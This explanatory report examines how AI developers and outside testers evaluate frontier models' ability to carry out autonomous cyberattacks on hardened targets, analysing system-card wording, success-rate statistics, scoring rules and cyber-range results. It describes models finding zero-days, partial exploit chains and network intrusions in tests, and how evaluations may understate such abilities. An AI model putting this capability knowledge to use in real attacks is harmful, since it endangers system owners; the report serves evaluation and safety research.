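# Absent or unreliable: what tests show about AI models' ability to attack hardened targets on their own

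## What it means to say a model cannot, or cannot reliably, attack a hardened target

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for the ability to break into computer systems, and use the results to decide who gets access and under what safeguards. The public sees these results mostly in system cards, which are the test reports developers publish with new models, and in reports by outside evaluators. A recurring question is whether a model can attack a well-protected system from start to finish without human help. If a model fails every attempt, it may lack the ability, or it may succeed so rarely that the testers stopped before seeing a success.

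When OpenAI launched its flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it described the model's limits in two ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that Sol and the cheaper Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits (working means of turning software flaws into unauthorized access or control), but that both were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in the company's tests. The launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, makes the weaker claim that Sol is better at helping people find and fix flaws than at "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks".

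A model that completed one such attack in three would be consistent with the second sentence but not the first. The second sentence also compares attack with repair. A model could be very good at attacking and still be better at repair, so read literally, the sentence sets no limit on attack ability. It also omits "autonomous" and "hardened", which are important qualifiers in the system card. The two statements are compatible, since a model that never succeeds is also unreliable, but only the first makes clear that testers saw no successes.

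Later in the launch post, OpenAI used a third wording, the most careful of the three. It wrote that in evaluations involving the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol "did not autonomously produce a functional full-chain exploit under the conditions tested". A full-chain exploit gets an attacker through all of a target's layers of protection, which often takes several flaws in combination. This wording describes the test results without ruling out a different result elsewhere. OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the full report published two weeks later, still used the word "unable".

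### Autonomous, end-to-end, hardened, reliable

An attack is **autonomous** if the model carries it out after an initial instruction, with no human directing the steps. For example, a tester might ask a model to reach a company's payroll records, then leave it to work alone overnight. If the tester instead checks in every hour and tells the model which leads to drop, the attack is not autonomous, even if the model writes all the code.

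OpenAI strictly limited human help when it tested GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts could supervise the model only for safety and to validate its results. They could not give it ideas or influence the direction of its research. OpenAI contrasted this with ordinary AI-assisted security work, in which a person points the model at a part of the target they know well and keeps it out of dead ends. Such help may decide the outcome even when it looks minor. When OpenAI tested Sol on hardened software, it identified the main bottleneck as judgment, including about which leads deserved deep effort, and a human expert could have supplied that judgment.

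An **end-to-end** attack goes through every stage, from the starting position to the final objective. Someone who wants a shop's customer records has to get into its network, find the machine that holds them and copy them out. A model that gets into the network but can't find that machine has completed only one stage. Sol's browser results were similarly partial. It found real flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but didn't produce a complete chain.

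What it means to say a model cannot attack a hardened target depends on where in the attack the test begins. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Sol on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for testing attacks and defenses. It limited its conclusion to cases where the model already has access to the network. An attacker without access would first have to get in. One benchmark in OpenAI's July list of tests also starts partway through an attack. OpenAI labeled it "End-to-End Exploit Development", but every task begins by giving the model a known flaw and a demonstration that triggers it.

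A **hardened** target has current patches and working protections, such as a laptop with this week's updates and active antivirus software. Most real systems fall between that and an unhardened target, such as an office server that nobody has updated for two years, and testers draw the line in different places.

UK AISI's two ranges show how much a target's hardening can matter. OpenAI reported that Sol completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts. UK AISI took this as evidence about small networks with weak security, such as those with no active defender (a person or system that notices and responds to intrusions). Sol never completed the second range, which was broadly similar in difficulty but had antivirus software on every machine and outdated protocols switched off.

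Astra's first working browser exploit succeeded against a version that OpenAI's experts later found lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra then adapted the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The card that reports this exploit also says that Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for their developers, saw no successful attacks by Astra on "fully hardened" targets. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams tested Astra against different targets.

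The June claim about Sol has the same weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests on current commercial software and devices with their production defenses switched on. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. In one case it found a zero-day, a flaw the software's maintainers did not yet know about, in phones with the latest security updates. The flaw let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. A fully updated phone is a hardened target by the plain definition above, yet Irregular saw "clear limitations against hardened targets" and OpenAI used the word "unable".

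One can defend "unable" here. The phone attack assumed that the malicious app was already on the device, so perhaps it was not end-to-end. Or perhaps "hardened" meant something stricter, like a modern browser with all its defenses. Either reading is reasonable, but OpenAI's one-sentence summary does not specify which one OpenAI intended.

**Reliable** is a matter of success rate, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds under stated test conditions. A locksmith who can open one door in ten is useless to a person locked out at midnight. A burglar with a hundred doors to choose from might be delighted with him. Evaluators have a pair of measures for these two points of view. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has success rate p, then

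pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a 1% chance of succeeding on both of two attempts. A related measure, the time horizon, is the length of tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model's time horizon therefore also depends on how much reliability the evaluator requires.

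In Irregular's tests on long, multi-stage attack scenarios, Sol solved 7 of 11 at least once, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%. Irregular concluded that the model "remains unreliable" at carrying out many types of cyber operation end to end on its own. These findings fit the launch post's "reliably" much better than the system card's "unable".

Unreliability gives defenders some protection. When OpenAI explained why it measures consistency, it cited the cost of finding flaws and the chance of evading systems that look for attempts at scale. An attacker whose model fails nine times in ten has to pay for the failures and risks someone noticing them. These failures matter a great deal in a network with an active defender, but hardly at all if the attacker is searching for flaws in a copy of the software on their own computer.

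### Four states behind one test result

Suppose a tester gives a model ten independent attempts at a single task. The model could be in any of four states. The rates in this table are only illustrations.

| State | Success rate per attempt | What ten attempts would usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Zero, or too low to matter | No successes |
| Present, but too rare for the test to see | 1 in 200 | No successes |
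| Present, but unreliable | 3 in 10 | A few successes |
| Reliable | 19 in 20 | Nine or ten successes |

The first two rows look the same to the tester. If a model succeeds in 1 of every 200 attempts on average, ten attempts will all fail about 95% of the time. An attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a model that scored zero in the test could still be useful to an attacker with more patience or money than the tester.

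"Absent" can mean a success rate of exactly zero, which no finite number of failures can establish, or a rate too low to matter over a realistic number of attempts. How many attempts are realistic depends on the attacker. A success rate of one in a million is effectively zero for someone who must break into a particular bank tonight, but it could matter if attempts become cheap enough to make millions of them.

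The boundary between unreliable and reliable is no clearer. Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts on the weakly defended network, a rate too low to count on in a single attempt. But if 70% is the true rate, two independent attempts would give a 91% chance of at least one success, which most attackers could accept.

A model can also be in different states for different targets, and for the same target under different conditions. Two conditions that come up constantly are the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt and a measure of the computing spent, and elicitation, which is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real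 use. By that principle, readers should take "unable" in a system card to mean unable so far, with the methods the evaluators tried.

The four states help place the June wordings. "Unable" puts Sol in the first row for hardened targets, although a model in the second row with a low enough success rate would have produced the same observations. The launch post is consistent with any of the first three rows. Irregular's results belong in the third, at least for the kinds of operation it tested.

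### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and the more serious Critical. A High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI gives two ways to do so, joined by a capitalized OR:

- by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets"; or
- through "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

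Critical also has two alternative conditions:

- With tools, the model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention; or
- it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has given it only a high-level goal.

Because the criteria for High are joined by "OR", OpenAI could treat Sol as High while calling it unable to attack hardened targets end to end. A model can reach High through its skill with vulnerabilities alone, and the criterion for end-to-end attacks requires only "reasonably" hardened targets. Similarly, a model could meet Critical by producing zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without ever having completed an attack on an organization.

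The June claim's phrase "end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" is close to the wording of Critical's second condition, but the test OpenAI singled out as evidence that Sol does not meet the Critical threshold was mainly about the first. In that test, Sol looked for exploitable flaws in widely used, hardened software and produced no working exploit of critical severity in standard configurations. This is good evidence about exploit development, but weaker evidence about whether a model could plan and carry out a novel attack on an organization, where the way in might not involve a new software flaw.

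None of the four conditions includes a success rate, a number of attempts or a maximum cost, and "many" systems could be five or five hundred. The wording can be read as requiring reliability or not. "Automating" may imply some reliability, since nobody would call a process automated if it usually failed, but removing a bottleneck to *scaling* attacks may not take much reliability if failed attempts are cheap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and raises the concern that AI could massively boost human attackers before it automates anything. It also says that Critical sounds extremely high.

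OpenAI sets numerical "indicative thresholds", in effect pass marks, for its automated tests. A group of company leaders then reviews the results, and the determination also rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This lets OpenAI discount a flawed test, or take seriously a single alarming success that barely moves an average. But it also means outsiders cannot tell from a published score whether a model has crossed OpenAI's capability threshold.

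Under the framework, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical one also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. These definitions may change, since OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models.

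On September 1, 2026, less than ten weeks after the Sol launch, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra may have improved on a capability that Sol, though described as "unable", already had at a low success rate, or the capability may have been absent in June and appeared within a single model generation.

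## What zero or a few successes can prove: the statistics

When a model fails every attempt at a task, the number of attempts determines how high its true success rate could plausibly be. If that rate is p and the attempts are independent, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Ten straight failures would happen about 60% of the time if the true rate were 5%, but only about 0.1% of the time if it were 50%.

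Statisticians usually draw the line at a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that n straight failures leave open at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A model with a success rate above the bound would fail all n attempts in fewer than 1 in 20 such tests. When n is large, the bound, p, is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so n × p is about 3.

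| Straight failures | Highest success rate left open | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 16 | 17% | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.0% |

To show that a rate is below 1%, a tester therefore needs 299 failures in a row, and to show that it is below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. That is a lot of testing when each attempt is long. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the report on the model that preceded Sol, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units in which models read and write text) for each attempt at a cyber range. At that limit, 299 attempts would take about 30 billion tokens for one model on one range.

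The 95% confidence level is a convention, and someone worried about a severe risk may want a higher one. At 99% confidence, ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with success rates up to 37%, and getting that limit below 1% takes 459 failures with no successes. At 95%, statistical software often gives a slightly higher limit, 31% for 0 of 10, because it splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends of an interval. With zero successes, the lower end is already zero, so the whole 5% can go to the upper end.

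Drug researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule of three for samples above 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a drug is harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. In tests of AI models, thoroughness depends on how well testers draw out the model's abilities and how many tokens they let it use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on computing changes the measured capability, so any bound on a success rate holds only for the conditions of the test.

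The bound is also an upper limit rather than an estimate of the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug-safety specialists, notes that the rule can suggest that unobserved side effects are more common than they are.

An agent that fails a task in every run may still solve it in later runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small baseline coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 programming tasks. Two modified agents then made 664 more runs on those 83 tasks. Ten of these runs succeeded, solving seven tasks at least once. The paper does not attribute these successes to the modifications. A task that the agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of remaining unsolved after eight runs, so a few later successes were to be expected even if the agent had not changed. The other 76 tasks remained unsolved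 after 16 runs each, which is still consistent with a success rate of up to 17% on each task.

Failures pooled across different tasks limit a model's average success rate more tightly than its success rate on any single task. If a model fails 16 attempts at each of 20 tasks, the 320 failures show that its average success rate over those tasks is below 1%. But its rate on any one task could still be as high as 17%, provided the other 19 rates are practically zero, and an attacker can concentrate on the task that works.

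### A few successes, and comparisons between models

One genuine success proves that the success rate is above zero, but little else. The standard measure of the remaining uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which testers can compute exactly from the number of successes and attempts. The interval contains every rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of seeing that many successes or more, and at least a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer.

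| Successes in ten attempts | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

In April 2026, the best result on UK AISI's corporate-network range was three successes in ten attempts, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The confidence interval for its success rate runs from one in 15 to two in three. Sol's 7 of 10 on the same kind of test is compatible with any rate from 35% to 93%. Even ten successes in ten attempts wouldn't establish a success rate of at least 19 in 20, which would take 59 successes in a row at 95% confidence.

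Many published error bars come from a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) was an early call for error bars on language-model evaluations, and the formula works well when there are thousands of test questions. With zero successes in ten attempts, however, it gives an error of zero, even though ten failures don't prove that the true rate is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the formula, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), on simulated tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The exact intervals are instead wider than they need to be, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the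 Wilson interval is 11% to 60%, which is narrower than the exact interval but not by enough to change the conclusions.

OpenAI seems to have used the simpler formula in the GPT-5.5 card, which reports that the model scored 90.5% ± 12.9% on UK AISI's expert-level tasks with five attempts at each. The top of that range is 103.4%, which is impossible. The numbers fit 19 solved tasks out of 21, for which the exact interval is about 70% to 99%.

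Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. Suppose an older model scores 0 of 10 and its successor 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap that large if the two models were equally good. In that case, the three successes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the 20 attempts. The chance that all three fall to the newer model is 120/1,140, or 10.5%. The chance that all three fall to the same model is double that, so the p-value is about 0.21, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05 for statistical significance.

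A score of 4 of 10 against 0 of 10 still misses the cutoff, with p at about 0.09, and 5 of 10 is the lowest score that meets it. A model with a true success rate of 30% gets five or more successes in ten attempts only 15% of the time. A ten-attempt test will therefore usually fail to confirm a real improvement from 0% to 30%. A jump from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 is even weaker evidence, with p at about 0.37. Twenty attempts each would help a good deal, since 0 of 20 against 6 of 20 gives a p of about 0.02.

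The two models may still differ in ability. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian comparison. If every success rate is assumed to be equally likely before the test, scores of 0 out of 10 for the older model and 3 out of 10 for the newer one give a probability of about 95% that the newer model has the higher rate. It is reasonable to suspect progress from this result, but it is weak evidence that the older model had no ability and the newer one acquired it. A model with a constant success rate of 15% would score 0 out of 10 about 20% of the time, and 3 or more about 18% of the time.

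### When repeated attempts help an attacker

As the number of independent attempts at a task grows, pass@k (at least one success) rises quickly and pass^k (nothing but successes) collapses:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k at p = 0.1 | pass@k at p = 0.3 | pass^k at p = 0.1 | pass^k at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
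| 10 | 65% | 97% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

An attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs 29 attempts at the lower rate and nine at the higher one. But this arithmetic holds only if the attacker loses little by failing, nobody notices the failures, and one failure does not make the next more likely.

Cost is the easiest of these to quantify. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average. A success therefore costs ten times as much as an attempt at a 10% success rate, and 200 times as much at a rate of 1 in 200. Irregular found that the average cost per success on its long attack scenarios fell by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, which would by itself explain a drop of roughly that size.

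Detection can undo most of the benefit of persistence. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until success or discovery succeeds with probability p/(p + (1 − p)d). With p = 0.1 and a one-in-two chance of discovery after each failure, that probability is 18%, even with unlimited attempts. If only one failure in ten leads to discovery, it is 53%.

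Independence is the condition that people most easily overlook. Suppose one of ten companies has a weakness that a model can always exploit, and the other nine have nothing it can use. The model's success rate across the ten is 10%. If it makes ten attempts against one company chosen at random, its chance of succeeding at least once is still 10%, not the 65% it would be if the attempts were independent, because every attempt depends on whether that company has the weakness.

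Real benchmarks behave somewhat like the ten companies. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran AI coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times, because it nearly always solved some tasks and almost never solved others. Putting a benchmark's average score into the formula for one task therefore exaggerates how much an attacker gains from retrying and understates how consistently the agent succeeds.

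Bjarnason and colleagues also tried setting the models' temperature to zero, which in principle removes randomness from their choices. Results still varied between runs, partly because of how the computing hardware handles calculations, so one attempt at temperature zero is still only one sample. They advise running each task several times and calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect a difference of the expected size.

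### How success rates multiply over many steps

Long attacks are difficult partly because the steps multiply. UK AISI's corporate-network range has 32 steps. If a model had to get through 32 independent steps, each with the same success rate and no second chances, its overall rate would be the per-step rate raised to the 32nd power:

| Success rate per step | Success rate over 32 steps |
|---|---|
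| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A small increase in the success rate of each step produces a large increase in the success rate of the whole attack. Raising the rate for each step from about 93% to about 96% raises the rate for the whole attack from 10% to 30%.

This model can underestimate or overestimate an agent's chances in a real attack. An agent that notices a mistake can often go back and try something else, and this ability can matter more than getting each step right the first time. With a 70% success rate per step and no second chances, an agent would complete all 32 steps about once in 90,000 attempts. With three independent tries at each step, its success rate would rise to 97.3% per step and about 42% overall.

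A single blocking step has the opposite effect. A model that is certain to complete 31 steps but cannot complete the other one will always score zero, even though its average over the steps is 97%. If it gets past that step one time in ten, it will complete the range 10% of the time, the same as a model that succeeds at 93% on every step. The two would have the same score but different prospects, since learning one skill would take the first model from 10% to 100%. Testers can tell them apart by checking where failed attempts stopped, because a blocking step stops them all in the same place.

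### Estimating success rates too low to observe

Multiplication can also reduce the number of attempts needed to measure rare successes. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed dividing a long task into ordered milestones, starting the model from a prepared position at each one, and multiplying the success rates. If a task has four milestones and the model passes each 10% of the time, it will complete the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average, and few testers could run that many. Seeing one success at each milestone takes an average of ten attempts per milestone, or 40 in total.

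In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues checked the method on ten tasks easy enough that they could measure the success rate directly. They made 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a full attempt as successful only if the model hit every milestone in order, the estimates agreed with the true rates on nine tasks. When they counted any correct final answer, the estimates were wrong on seven tasks and consistently too low, because the models had found routes that didn't go through the prescribed milestones.

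Højmark and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks with a natural order, which should have favored the method. A computer network usually offers an attacker more than one way through, so the error could well be larger there. Underestimating a model's success is the dangerous kind of error. The researchers also tested a method in which a human expert picks the most promising of the model's suggested next moves and the evaluator discounts the result for the help. This second method underestimated success on every task.

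Sometimes the model fails at every milestone too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a record can prove about an attacker, or any other user, who keeps trying. It uses a result from Phuong's evaluation, in which two early Gemini models failed ten times out of ten at each of four milestones. From this, the paper calculates, at 97.5% confidence, how many tries a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone separately. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model keeps its progress.

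This difference probably matters in practice for cyberattacks. An intruder has to begin again if the defender throws it out after each mistake, but not if it keeps a foothold in the network. The same forty failures would be fairly reassuring if the intruder had to start over each time, but nearly worthless as evidence if it did not. Both figures also assume that there is no other route to the goal, that the prepared starting positions are no harder than the ones a model would reach by itself, and that the chance of success never rises above its tested level, whatever has happened before. The last assumption fails if the model learns from its failures or if there is a hidden common cause, like the weakness at one company in ten.

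Testers can also extrapolate from rates they can measure to rates they can't. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied harmful answers, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals. For each question, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even when that probability was tiny. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the sample of questions grew, so they could forecast the highest probability among 90,000 questions from a sample of 900. In tests of misuse, 86% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

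An estimate that is off by a factor of ten is still useful when there is no other, but it could put a 10% success rate at 1%. The method also depends on being able to compute the probability of a specific short answer directly from the model, without waiting for the answer to appear. A cyberattack involves thousands of actions and has no single correct text, so researchers have no comparable way to compute the probability that a model will complete one.

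More recent work suggests that the general problem is still hard. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) reports that the standard methods for predicting the results of very many attempts from a few have statistical flaws that make them less accurate. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing rare behaviors on demand so that researchers can study them. In its tests, no training method from earlier work beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and training the model on them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists a growing number of techniques borrowed from the study of rare events. For now, a tester who wants to know the success rate of an end-to-end attack mostly has to run the attack many times.

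### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Testers also must choose how to score a set of attempts, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 uses a different rule for each of three kinds of cyber test. For contest puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each puzzle and reported pass@12. For flaws in web applications, it reported pass@1, the average success rate, over three attempts. It counted a cyber-range scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

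The table shows what each rule would give, on average, to a model with the same success rate on every task.

| Test and rule | Rate of 2% | Rate of 10% | Rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest puzzles, pass@12 | 22% | 72% | 99% |
| Web flaws, pass@1 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Range scenarios, one success in 16 | 28% | 81% | over 99% |

A model that fails nine times in ten would look strong on the puzzles and the ranges and weak on the web flaws, but those scores would not show that it was worse at web flaws.

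The rule for puzzles is even more generous than it looks. The usual way to estimate pass@12 from 16 attempts is to calculate the share of all possible sets of 12 that contain a success. By this method, one success in 16 earns 75% of full credit, and two earn 95%. OpenAI says its figure is taken "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt), which could mean that a single success earned full credit.

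Pass@1, which OpenAI uses to measure "consistency" on web flaws, is stricter than the other two rules, but it is an average. A model that always exploits half the flaws and never exploits the rest gets the same 50% score as an inconsistent model that exploits every flaw half the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates such cases by sorting tasks into those that an agent solves every time, sometimes or never, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of outcome as a separate measure. Three attempts per flaw are too few to sort flaws this way reliably, because a model that exploits a flaw half the time will still succeed on all three attempts one time in eight.

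The pass-or-fail rule for ranges is good at detecting that an ability exists, which is a sensible aim for a safety test, but it gives almost no information about how often the ability works. A scenario passed with one success in 16 attempts is compatible with success rates from about 0.2% to 30%, and a failed scenario with rates from zero to 17%. These ranges overlap so much that a model can switch between pass and fail by luck. Of three successive models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed one of OpenAI's 15 scenarios, GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at it, but a model with a 10% success rate would fail all 16 attempts nearly one time in five.

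Outside testers' results in the same card also depend on how success is counted. On UK AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 19 percentage points with five attempts and by 14 with one. On Irregular's 11 long scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved seven at least once, compared with five for GPT-5.4, but its average success rate was nearly three times as high. Sol later did about as well as GPT-5.5 on both of Irregular's measures.

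Most of these ambiguities would disappear if developers published the number of successes and attempts for each task. Readers could then apply whichever rule suited their question. In OpenAI's range table, a scenario appears as "PASS" whether the model completed it once in 16 attempts or all 16 times.

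## Experiments in simulated networks

The most direct way to test whether a model can complete an attack is to let it attack a network. A cyber range allows this without harming anyone because its machines and their weaknesses are artificial. Its builders also know which steps lead to the objective, so they can record how far each attempt got as well as whether it finished.

UK AISI has tested about a dozen models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second test, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. In both tests, the model starts with access to the network and has to carry out the rest of the attack alone.

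### From no completions to six in ten

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower.

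UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, could do this a month later.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the report | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

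Each version made only ten attempts, so the rise from three successes to six could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because no model had completed that range before. A conclusion from the April report that Mythos Preview lacked the ability to complete it would have been out of date by May, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model. UK AISI notes that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model.

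The three different scores reported for GPT-5.5 are harder to explain. OpenAI reported one success in ten attempts when it released the model in April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news article about UK AISI's report on the model, gives two successes, and UK AISI's post in May gives three. None of the three accounts mentions the other figures.

The most likely explanation is that UK AISI kept testing. GPT-5.5's average score on UK AISI's short expert-level tasks also rose, from 66.7% in OpenAI's report to 71.4% in The Decoder's article, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 52.4%. If the tasks had changed, GPT-5.4's score would probably have changed too, so the increase seems to come from new attempts or a different version of GPT-5.5. A different version could also explain the third score. The Decoder's coverage of the May results labeled OpenAI's model in UK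 AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", although UK AISI's text calls it GPT-5.5.

Chance alone could produce scores like these, since a model with a true success rate of 20% scores one, two or three out of ten in 77% of such tests. All three scores also support the conclusion that the ability was not absent, because GPT-5.5 could sometimes finish the range. The differences between them matter more for ranking the models. GPT-5.5 looks well behind the April version of Mythos Preview if it succeeded once, but level with it if it succeeded three times.

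GPT-5.6 Sol did better still, with 7 of 10 on a UK AISI corporate network. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* added results for two models that anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, released in June, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both open models are well behind the best closed ones, but their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

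### What the number of steps adds

No model completed The Last Ones until April 2026, so pass/fail results alone would have shown no progress before then. UK AISI also counted the steps models completed, mainly because step counts can reveal partial progress, and these showed that newer models were getting further.

Most of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 comes from three attempts in which Mythos Preview got past the point where its other attempts stalled and completed every step. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, so the seven that failed averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16.

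One would expect this pattern if a few hard steps in the middle of the range stopped most attempts. In that case, Opus 4.6 may have been closer to finishing than its zero completions suggest. But an average of 18 could also come from seven attempts that stalled at very different points, and the published averages don't show which happened.

UK AISI reported that in the April attempts on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it never got that far. GPT-5.5 had the same problem.

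Completing 16 of 32 steps does not necessarily mean overcoming half the difficulty, and the step count does not show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and UK AISI could not tell from this whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A specialized tool might greatly help a model that lacks the skill, but might not do the same for one that cannot sustain a plan.

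Irregular has proposed a scoring system that would help with this. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* asks the designers of a scenario to rate the difficulty of every step before any model tries it, on a scale based on human ability. They rate separate skills, such as gathering information and staying undetected, so that when a model stalls, testers can see which skill the step called for. The step ratings then combine into a difficulty score for the whole scenario:

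difficulty = planning/5 + ln(Σ e^(sᵢ) − (n − 1)),

where sᵢ is the rating of step i, n is the number of steps, and "planning" is a rating of how hard it is to hold the whole operation together. The formula gives most weight to the hardest step. Two steps rated 3.0 combine to 3.7, for instance, and not to 6.

A long chain of easy steps can still be a hard task. Thirty-two steps rated 3.0, each within reach of a newcomer to the field, combine to a rating of 6.4. The planning term can add up to two more points, which would put the scenario in the band that Irregular considers suitable for experts.

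### How results rise with the token budget

UK AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, which may cut off some attempts that would have succeeded with more. The choice of limit therefore affects which models appear to lack the ability.

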